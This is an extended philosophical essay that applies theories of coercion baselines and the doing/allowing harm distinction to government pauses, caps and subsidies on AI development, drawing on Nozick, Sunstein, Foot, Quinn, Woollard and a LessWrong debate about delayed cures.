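In Nozick's best-known example, the normal and moral baselines give different results. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning tells him that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns him. Nozick thought we should use whichever course of events the person receiving the proposal prefers, so the slave has received a threat.

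Critics have attacked several parts of this. David Lyons objected to letting the recipient's preference decide. Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to be a baseline. A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. The same worry applies to using the current pace of AI as a baseline. If companies advanced more slowly next year because they ran out of good ideas, people would get less than they were used to, but nobody would have taken anything from them.

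Nozick's rule is especially hard to apply to AI because eight billion people have different preferences about AI, whereas the slave example involves only one person's preference about his beatings. Ruth's patient would prefer a year in which AI advances by 4 units, while a father who fears for his children might prefer one in which it doesn't advance at all.

Other philosophers use what people are owed as the only baseline. Kiener describes an employer who says, "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", and another who threatens to fire a woman unless she sleeps with him. Both threaten an employee with losing her job, but most people think that only the second coerces her. These philosophers can explain the difference, because an employer is entitled to insist on the work but not on sex.

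The Sanders–Casar bill would set up a similar exchange, because a company could deploy an advanced system only if the government approved it. Companies now release most systems without asking, so they may see this as a threat to stop them from doing something they normally do. But if nobody is entitled to expose the public to a serious danger, the government is not threatening to take away anything they had a right to do.

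On this baseline, how we judge the cap depends on what rights people have. One view is that patients have no right to a cure that nobody has invented, while everyone has a right not to face a risk of extinction that they never accepted. On that view, the cap takes nothing patients were owed and gives the public part of what it was owed. A libertarian might answer that researchers have a right to do research and patients have a right to buy whatever the researchers freely sell. On her view, the cap takes something from both groups, even if it lets AI advance at twice today's pace.

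This disagreement is about rights, so measuring the speed of AI more precisely won't resolve it. Critics also risk arguing in a circle. If a policy harms people only when it gives them less than they are owed, a critic can't use the harm to prove that they were owed more. Kiener reports that circularity is one objection to moralised accounts of coercion.

### Government inaction as a baseline

In his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked attempts to avoid arguments about rights by treating a world without a rule as neutral and making the rule's supporters justify the change. The article discusses the US Supreme Court's 1905 decision in *Lochner v. New York*. According to Reason's *Lochner and Liberty*, the law at issue banned bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four,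 ruling that it violated the freedom of bakers and their employers to agree on longer hours.

Sunstein thought the Court had made a mistake about baselines. According to David Bernstein's article *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein argued that judges of that era treated the common law of property and contract as natural, when people had made it. They also saw the existing distribution of wealth as natural, and government inaction as the neutral point from which any regulation departed. But a baker who agreed to work 80 hours a week did so under laws that determined who owned the bakery and what happened if he broke his contract. If those laws were also choices, the government was already involved before it limited his hours.

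Bernstein examined whether the judges of the time really thought this way. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) called Bernstein's article extremely valuable though incomplete, and conceded that his own had not been a work of legal history. The philosophical claim doesn't depend on what the judges had in mind in 1905. Treating existing arrangements as neutral is a choice, and anyone who makes it should be able to defend it.

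The claim applies to AI, because the 4 units of progress in the example depend partly on government. Courts enforce AI companies' contracts, company law protects their investors from losing more than they put in, and the White House gives data centres faster permits. Suppose the faster permits account for 1 of the 4 units. If the government ended them, AI would advance by 3 units, which is a slowdown on the counterfactual-trajectory baseline. Yet an official could reasonably say that the government had only stopped speeding AI up.

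Sunstein's argument shows that an opponent of the cap can't win simply by calling it an intervention, because the trajectory she wants to protect also depends on laws. It doesn't show that the cap is a good idea, or that inaction is never a sensible default. Bakers might have been better off choosing their own hours, and there are good reasons to be wary of governments that restrict research.

### Choosing a baseline for a question

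Even if every baseline involves a choice, people may not be free to pick whichever one suits them. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote an influential book on coercion in 1987, accepted several baselines and thought that the choice between them depended on what was at issue in a particular claim (Anderson 2023, *Notes to Coercion*). For the questions that interest people most, such as whether a threat is wrongful or excuses the person who gives in to it, he thought the answer required a moral baseline.

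The same approach works for the speed of AI. A legislator who wants to know what will change if she votes for the cap should compare the expected result with her best forecast of what happens if she votes against it. An official who wants to know whether his inspectors can keep up next year should compare next year's pace with the one they are used to. Someone who wants to know whether the world is better off with AI progress than without it has to imagine a world with no further development, including all the other dangers it would face. And a company that demands compensation because the cap has cut its profits has to show that it was entitled to the profits it lost.

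The right baseline depends on the question, and the wrong one can lead to a bad decision. If the legislator uses the current pace, she will conclude that the rule saves 10,000 lives when it results in 20,000 more deaths. If the official uses the counterfactual trajectory, he will expect an easier year when his inspectors' workload is about to double.

Each comparison still involves some choice. The legislator has to decide whether her forecast should include the chance of a panicked ban, and the official has to decide whether to count doublings or hours. But both can give reasons for their choices, and other people can check whether the two would choose the same way if the results favoured the other side.

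The question about harm is harder because people mean different things by it. When Ruth's patient asks whether the cap has harmed her, she may be asking whether she would have lived without the cap. If AI would have advanced by 4 units a year, the answer is yes. She may also be asking whether the government has wronged her. The forecast can't settle that, because the answer depends on what the government owed her, and perhaps also on whether it took the cure away or only failed to let it come sooner.

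## Whether a slowdown does harm or allows it

Many people think that taking something from a patient is harder to justify than failing to give it to her. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, illustrates the idea with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, her two passengers will die, and it seems permissible to drive on. In another version, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto the trapped man. Pushing it seems wrong, even though one man would die and two would live, just as when she drives on in the first version.

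A pause could resemble either version, which is why Ruth couldn't tell whether saving 13,000 people from accidents would justify 12,000 deaths from a delayed cure. A sceptic might argue that there is no fact about which version it resembles:

1. Whether a policy does harm or allows it depends on the baseline we compare it with.
2. With AI, the choice of baseline is arbitrary.
3. So whether a slowdown does harm or allows it is arbitrary too.

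The choice of baseline is less arbitrary than the second step suggests, because different questions call for different baselines. The first step may also be false, in which case the argument fails even if no baseline is better than another. Some philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it by comparing the harm with what would otherwise have happened, and others by looking at how the agent's conduct led to the harm.

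### Comparing the harm with what would have happened

Shelly Kagan considers a test on which an agent does harm, rather than allowing it, if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test, a woman who holds a man's head under water does harm, because he would have lived without her, while a woman who watches him drown allows harm, because he would have drowned anyway.

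Kagan also gives a case where the test goes wrong, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. The king clearly only allows this death. But if the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so according to the test, the king did harm.

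The test is just as unreliable with governments. Suppose Congress pauses AI for a year and a patient dies waiting for a cure. If the United States had never had a Congress, it might not have had the laws and public research that AI companies depend on, and without them there would have been no cure to delay. In that case, by Kagan's test, the pause merely allowed her death. But if Congress had only been on holiday that year, she would have lived, so by the same test the pause did harm. The sceptic is right about tests like these, because the answer depends on whether we imagine that Congress never existed or that it was away for a year.

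Kagan tried several repairs and rejected them all. In the last, we imagine everything unchanged except the agent's response to the situation. Then even the woman who watches a man drown does harm, because he would have lived if she had responded differently, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears. Kagan used such cases to try to discredit the distinction altogether.

According to Jonathan Bennett, an agent allows harm if most of the other things she could have done at the time would have led to the same harm. Otherwise, she does the harm. A gardener who pours salt on a slug does harm, because the slug would have survived almost anything else she might have done. If she leaves a slug in the path of a car, she allows harm, because it would also have died if she had done most other things, such as tying her shoelaces or going home.

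On this account, a pause that delays the cure does harm, as in the salt example, because only a few of Congress's options, such as banning the training of new models, would cause the delay. The cure would still arrive on time if Congress spent the year on farm subsidies or did nothing. If Congress leaves AI alone and an AI system kills people, Congress allowed those deaths, because most of its other options would have led to the same result. The account doesn't require us to decide whether the proper baseline is today's pace or no progress at all. But we would need to forecast the results of many different laws and find some way to count them, which is harder than counting the ways a gardener can move her arms.

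Bennett's answer can also depend on procedure. Suppose an earlier law will halt AI training on 1 January unless Congress passes one particular bill. Almost anything Congress does now leads to a pause, so on Bennett's account Congress merely allows the patient's death if it doesn't pass the bill. That may be right, but the same reasoning has trouble with preemption, as Frances Howard-Snyder showed. Suppose an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died almost whatever Sassan did, so Bennett's account implies that Sassan only allowed the death, even though he shot Victor. Congress would be in Sassan's position if it banned AI research on a day when the president was about to ban it by decree.

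Woollard blames these failures on the assumption that an agent who does or allows harm must make a difference to whether it happens. Sassan killed Victor without making a difference to whether Victor died. If Woollard is right, we can't tell doing from allowing just by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened.

Bennett himself thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral importance. In his view, killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. Congress can avoid imposing a pause by doing almost anything else, whereas preventing an AI disaster would take much skill and effort. If this fully explains our judgements, Ruth should ignore the distinction and ask how many people each policy would save and how hard it would be to carry out.

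James Rachels also doubted that the distinction matters. He compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The two men seem equally bad. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction affects how much justification a harm needs, and neither man had any. The reply matters for AI because a government that allowed a catastrophe out of laziness could deserve as much blame as one that caused it.

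### Looking at what the agent did

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, held that an agent does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. In her view, an agent allows harm by failing to stop a sequence that someone or something else started, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it.

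On the usual reading of Foot, Congress allows the patient's death, even though it had to pass a law to do so, because it did not start the cancer and the pause only holds back a cure that would have stopped it. A company that releases a system that kills people does harm, because it starts a new sequence of events, while a government that could have stopped the release allows the harm, unless it also helped the company build the system.

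Some of the people who would die because of a pause are still healthy when it begins, which invites the objection that there is not yet a sequence leading to their deaths for Congress to allow. Quinn raised this kind of objection with the case of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day the man rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The neighbour was in no danger beforehand, but the man surely didn't kill him. Woollard answers that timing doesn't matter, only whether the sequence is independent of the agent in the right way. A cancer that begins during a pause is as independent of Congress as one that began years earlier. Woollard admits that Foot never fully explained this independence.

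On Quinn's own account, an agent does harm if the part of their conduct that most directly explains the harm is an action, and allows harm if that part is an inaction. Banning AI training is an action, so a pause does harm, whereas failing to fund a laboratory is an inaction, so it allows harm. But Quinn said little about what makes something an action, and Woollard suggests borrowing Kagan's test. If Congress did not exist, it would be false that Congress had banned training, so the ban is an action, but it would still be true that Congress had not funded the laboratory, so that is an inaction. This test involves a comparison, but applying it doesn't require knowing how fast AI would have advanced.

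Quinn allowed one exception. Suppose a passenger on a train sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks he kills that person, because he lets the train run to serve his own purpose. If he had left it running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have let the person die. By this reasoning, a government that lets companies take dangerous risks because it wants to win an AI race may do harm even if it gives them no money, while a government that stays out because it distrusts its own regulators would only allow the harm.

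According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard also develops Foot's account by asking whether an unbroken chain of what she calls substantial facts leads from the agent's conduct to the harm. The fact that someone pushed a boulder is substantial, unlike the fact that nobody stopped it. If the chain has a gap where something failed to happen, the agent usually only allows the harm. The exception is when a missing barrier belonged to the victim, because its absence can then count as part of the chain.

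A pause makes the company stop training its model, so no cure arrives and the patient dies of cancer. The pause leads to her death only through the absence of a cure. On Woollard's account, the pause therefore allows her death, unless the cure in some sense belonged to her. Whether it did depends on what she was entitled to, not on how fast AI normally advances.

The first step of the sceptic's argument is therefore true of Kagan's test and partly true of Bennett's, but false of the accounts of Foot, Quinn and Woollard. Those three accounts differ on whether a pause does harm, but none requires choosing a baseline speed for AI.

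### A safety net that nobody has put up

Philosophers have described many cases in which someone's only action is to remove a protection. In one by Jeff McMahan, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put up, and an enemy pulls the net away. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper. In another version, the firefighter moves the net to catch two people jumping from a different building, and McMahan thinks the firefighter merely allows the first jumper to die.

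The enemy is malicious and the firefighter is not, which may affect our judgement. Woollard therefore compares two cases in which a man has the same motive, taking a net to save his wife. Woollard thinks he may take back a net he brought himself, which allows the jumper's death, but may not take a net that belongs to the jumper, which does harm.

McMahan concludes that removing a protection counts as allowing harm, rather than doing it, only if the agent provided the protection and it either still depends on further help from her or has not yet started to work. A government that stopped paying for cancer research under the Genesis Mission would meet these conditions, like the firefighter who moves his own net. A government that shut down a private laboratory would be removing a protection that someone else provided, so on McMahan's view it would be doing harm.

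But a cure that nobody has invented is unlike a net that is already in place. Congress would be more like someone who stops the firefighter on his way to the building. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a third category, alongside doing and allowing harm, which he calls preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse when the agent doesn't own what the victim needs. Congress doesn't own the companies' computers, so on his view it would need a better reason for imposing a pause than for failing to fund research. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, who also favour a third category, hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing it.

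The charge that a pause kills patients is stronger against a government that imposes one than against a company that pauses voluntarily. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing for two reasons: the victim loses only life she would have had with the agent's help, and preventing the death would mean interfering with the agent. Both reasons apply to Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. If Congress imposes the delay, the patient loses life she would have had with a company's help, not Congress's, so the first reason does not apply.

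If a compulsory pause does fall between doing harm and allowing it, a net gain of 1,000 lives may or may not justify the loss of 12,000. These philosophers rank the categories but don't say how much more serious one is than another. One person could reasonably require the pause to save 20,000 lives, and another 15,000.

### Losses and the normal course of events

The sceptic could reply that these judgements about nets and boulders depend on a baseline without our noticing. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under one plan, 200 people would certainly live and 400 would die. The other gave a one-in-three chance that everyone would live and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. The certain plan was chosen by 72 percent of people when the question described the results as lives saved, but by 22 percent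 when it described the same results as deaths. Perhaps people object to doing harm only because they see it as a loss, and excuse allowing harm because they see it as a missed gain.

Kamm answers with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to hospital for protection against venomous snakes that will reach the town in a few hours. The driver will be too late unless she runs over a healthy person blocking the road. It seems wrong to run over the one to save the five, and dislike of losses can't explain that judgement, because all six stand to lose a life they now have.

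Kamm also thinks the correct baseline for telling doing from allowing is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where a harm has more than one sufficient cause. For a pause, that would be the course AI would take without one. Colombo objects that Kamm can be confident of this baseline only because she already accepts a particular account of the distinction. Even so, her baseline is definite. Forecasting AI's course without a pause may be very hard, but that doesn't make the choice of baseline arbitrary.

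Another possible baseline is the normal course of events, but "normal" can mean either usual or proper. If a houseplant dies while its owner is at home, people say that she killed it by not watering it. They don't say this of her neighbour, who didn't water it either. Watering the plant was her job, so they treat her watering it as the normal course of events and her failure to do so as the cause of death. Their judgment about who killed the plant therefore depends on a moral opinion about whose job it was to water it.

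This makes the reasoning circular when people use the distinction to defend a moral opinion about AI. Someone who believes that companies may build what they like will see development as normal and a pause as interference, while someone who believes that nobody may expose the public to serious danger will see the companies as interfering. Both could then say that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and take this as support for what they already believed.

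Experiments that Cushman and colleagues reported in 2008 suggest that people's moral opinion of an action affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing harm. But the distinction can't simply be a moral one. Parents who fail to feed their children allow a terrible harm, while someone who kills in self-defence does a harm that most people accept.

Philosophical accounts face the same danger. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of Woollard's book, questions her use of "normal presuppositions" and argues that she seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm. Her account also depends openly on what belongs to whom. The sceptic could therefore argue that the classification depends on people's rights, rather than on a baseline, and that which rights people have is arbitrary. That second claim is much harder to believe, because people who disagree about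 whether a patient has a right to a cure that nobody has invented still give each other reasons, and some of those reasons are better than others.

Alastair Norcross makes a more radical objection, to the idea of harm itself. He holds that no act simply harms a person, and that we can say only that it leaves her worse off than she would be under one alternative and better off than under another. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary view against him. If Norcross is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a pause harms patients until someone names the alternative, but the same would be true of asking whether poisoning harms them.

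### Changing the pace by doing nothing

The sceptic's argument is more appealing if one confuses inaction with the status quo. Ritov and Baron used insurance policies to separate the two, and one can do the same with the pace of AI.

| | The government acts | The government does not act |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps its present pace | It caps progress just as AI begins to speed up its own development | It leaves the laws alone while progress is steady |
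| AI changes pace | It bans training, or pays for new data centres | It lets a subsidy lapse and AI slows, or it leaves self-improvement unregulated and AI speeds up |

Status quo bias would draw people to the top row, and omission bias would draw them to the right-hand column. The distinction between doing and allowing roughly follows the columns, so someone who wants to keep AI at its present speed whatever happens can't rely on it. Keeping the speed steady sometimes requires a new law that stops people from doing what they want.

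The distinction between doing and allowing harm only roughly matches the one between acting and not acting, because people can do harm without acting and allow it by acting. Foot observed that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance himself. Bennett described a man who phones his lawyer to cancel a regular donation, and so allows a child to starve.

Suppose that ending a subsidy for AI would slow AI from 100 to 90 and delay a cure. Congress can end the subsidy by doing nothing if it expires on 31 December, but has to vote to repeal it if it has no expiry date. Quinn's account implies that Congress would allow harm by letting the subsidy expire but do harm by repealing it, though he thought that withdrawing aid might need some special treatment, which he never specified. McMahan's account implies that Congress only allows harm either way, because it is withdrawing its own help.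 McMahan's answer is more believable, since a dying patient's complaint against Congress can hardly depend on whether the bill had an expiry date.

Leaving AI self-improvement unregulated is a different kind of inaction because the government withdraws nothing. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and one kills people, the company that built it has done harm, while the government has usually only allowed it. An official who says that the government left everything as it was would be overlooking how AI had changed, even though the law had not.

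Inaction is harder to judge when the agent caused the problem. Suppose Congress bans AI training in 2027 and the ban lasts until repealed. Members in 2029 can leave it in place without doing anything new. But if the ban did harm when Congress passed it, Congress is hardly a bystander two years later. Nathan Hanna discusses a woman who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it that afternoon. If she says nothing, she allows her earlier act to become a killing but does not commit a second one.

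Hanna thinks she should warn him rather than save five strangers from drowning, so her silence is worse than merely allowing a death. But if she could deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious person, she should stay silent, even if five people were about to drink the tea. Her silence is therefore not as bad as killing. A legislature that keeps its own harmful ban would also fall between doing harm and allowing it, as would a company that does not withdraw a dangerous model it released last year, though it still could.

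### The argument about missed cures

In 2026, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued on the online forum LessWrong about whether a slowdown does harm or only allows it. Barnett wrote that a pause would probably do "grave harm to billions of currently living people", because new treatments would reach them later. He said that if he had cancer and someone stopped the development of a cure until the cancer killed him, that person would have harmed him. He added that calling the cure a forgone benefit would make no difference, because he would still be dead.

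Another participant objected that people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, or an agency that refused to fund the work. Barnett replied that if someone held a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, the patient would certainly be harmed. He thought a law forcing AI companies to stop was the same kind of act, unlike a person's choice not to work on medicine.

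The objector agreed about the gunman but denied that force determines whether someone does harm or allows it. A surgeon who abandons a patient halfway through an operation does harm without forcing anyone. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the strangers the scientist might have cured.

Barnett couldn't see why it mattered whether anyone could sue, and he was right that lawsuits are a poor guide, since a dictator who poisons a river does harm even if no court can reach him. The objector then argued more carefully that people who die of cancer are harmed, but by the disease. On this view, saying that regulation causes the harm makes regulators responsible for it and holds them to the higher standard that applies to people who do harm. Barnett could say instead that regulation costs lives, and "cost" is the word Bostrom uses. The objector thought this wording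 still treated Barnett's preferred policy as the default, but at least it didn't accuse regulators of doing harm.

The charge about defaults is partly fair. When Barnett says that a pause delays cures, he compares it with AI's course without a pause. A legislator deciding how to vote needs this comparison, so Barnett can fairly make it, but he can't fairly infer from it alone that regulators do harm. The objector also assumes a default. Saying that regulation merely fails to prevent deaths from cancer assumes a world without the cure as the starting point, and Barnett could complain that this makes the objector's preferred policy the default.

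Barnett mainly objects to the conduct of people who forcibly stop others from helping. The objector's main point is about ownership, that patients have no right to the results of a scientist's work. Neither argument really relies on a default. Hanser combines conduct and ownership, and on his view each consideration is partly right. The objector also made an exception for work that public money has already paid for, which could matter for a cure that came out of the Genesis Mission. A patient whose taxes paid for a discovery may have a claim to it that she would not have to a private company's discovery.

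Barnett's surgeon is a poor stand-in for an AI company. The surgeon has a particular patient and the operation is ready to go ahead, whereas an AI cure may be years away and nobody knows whom it will save. The gunman also seems to have no good reason for what he does. A closer comparison would be a police officer who stops a fire engine heading to a fire because its brakes are failing and it may hit a crowd. Whether she is right depends largely on how bad the brakes are. Barnett accepts a similar point, since he says his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

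### Opposing both because both do harm

Ruth could use the distinction between doing and allowing harm to answer the reversal test. She could argue that slowing AI down would do harm to patients by blocking their cures, and that speeding it up would do harm to the public by putting everyone at risk. If a government may not do harm to reach a speed of 95 or 105, she would not have to claim that 100 has better consequences than either.

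Bostrom and Ord leave room for an answer like this. They consider only consequences, and they admit that their story of the poisoned water may differ from real life in other ways, including the distinction between acting and allowing. In the story, people only have to let intelligence rise as the poison disappears, whereas in real life they would have to raise it. Someone who thinks this difference matters can approve of letting intelligence rise and object to raising it without being biased.

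But if Ruth objects to both policies as harm that a government does, her objection doesn't apply to a chip factory that happens to open late or early. If she would be sorry about a late opening and also about an early one, she still prefers the present speed for some reason she hasn't given.

Ruth's answer also has to deal with what governments already do. The US government helps AI companies, for example with faster permits for data centres, but it also restricts them, and in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market. Suppose AI's current speed is 100, with government support adding 15 and restrictions taking away 5. The government is already doing harm through its support if speeding AI up does harm, and through its restrictions if slowing AI down does. Ruth's principle is therefore a reason to end both, which would slow AI from 100 to 90.

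Her principle allows this. A government that ends its own support withdraws its help, and one that ends a restriction stops blocking help from others. Ruth might reply that changing the present policies suddenly would be unfair to companies that have planned around them. That is a good reason to keep promises until they run out, but not to renew them, and it has little to do with whether 100 is a good speed.

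Bostrom and Ord ask critics of parental control whether parents should have less of it than they do now. We can likewise ask Ruth whether governments should have less influence over the pace of AI than they do now. If she says yes, she passes the reversal test, but she is then arguing for change. If she says that both more influence and less would be wrong, she has to explain why the present amount is right, and she can't get that explanation from the rule against doing harm.

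Ruth's two objections may not be equally strong either. If the government funds a company and its system kills people, a chain of events leads from the money to the deaths, and the victims were not already dying of something else. If the government imposes a pause, a disease kills people whom a company might have saved. For Foot and Woollard, the subsidy is closer to doing harm and the pause is closer to allowing it, though the company's own choices make the government's part in the subsidy case less direct. For Hanser, the pause falls in a category between doing and allowing harm. The two are about equal only on Quinn's account, since the government's contribution is an action in both.

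Yet Quinn's reason for the constraint also counts more heavily against the subsidy. He argues that if others could kill a man whenever they gained more than he lost, his body would not really be his own. The same is true if a government can gamble with his life whenever the expected benefits to others are large enough. A patient who misses a cure has a serious complaint too, but her authority over her own body doesn't obviously extend to what companies may build.

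Uncertainty seems to favour the other side. In Ruth's example, a pause is sure to delay a cure, while a subsidy only raises the chance of a disaster. Uncertainty alone doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. A woman who puts small doses of poison in her victim's meals kills him if he dies, even if he had a 20 percent chance of surviving. But people accept many small risks from one another, and driving would be wrong if it were wrong to do anything that might kill somebody.

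Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend this worry to almost everything we do, since almost all of it will lead to some harm in the distant future that we can't foresee. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, perhaps we should do as little as possible. Unforeseen benefits may be just as likely, but Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report the reply that doing good has no special moral importance to match that of doing harm. A rule that made governments as passive as possible would let AI speed up or slow down by itself, rather than keep it at its present pace.

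Charlotte Unruh offers a way out of this paralysis, which is to consider how an action changes people's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Suppose a subsidy would raise a healthy young woman's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 0.2 percentage points and lower her chance of dying of a disease by 0.5 points. She is safer overall, so she has little to complain about. If the subsidy instead raised her risk from AI by 0.8 points, she would be in more danger overall and would have a real objection. A pause could likewise make most people safer while taking away the last hope of someone who is already dying. Ruth's two objections may therefore come from different people, and their strength depends on the same uncertain figures as the assessment of consequences.

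If a government already subsidizes AI, the order in which it acts could matter as much as the total number of lives at stake. Ending the subsidies would slow AI by withdrawing help, and the government would stop adding to a danger it may be partly responsible for. Patients would still wait longer for cures, but on most of these accounts the government would only be allowing that harm. It would need a much stronger justification to forbid a private laboratory from looking for a cure with its own money.
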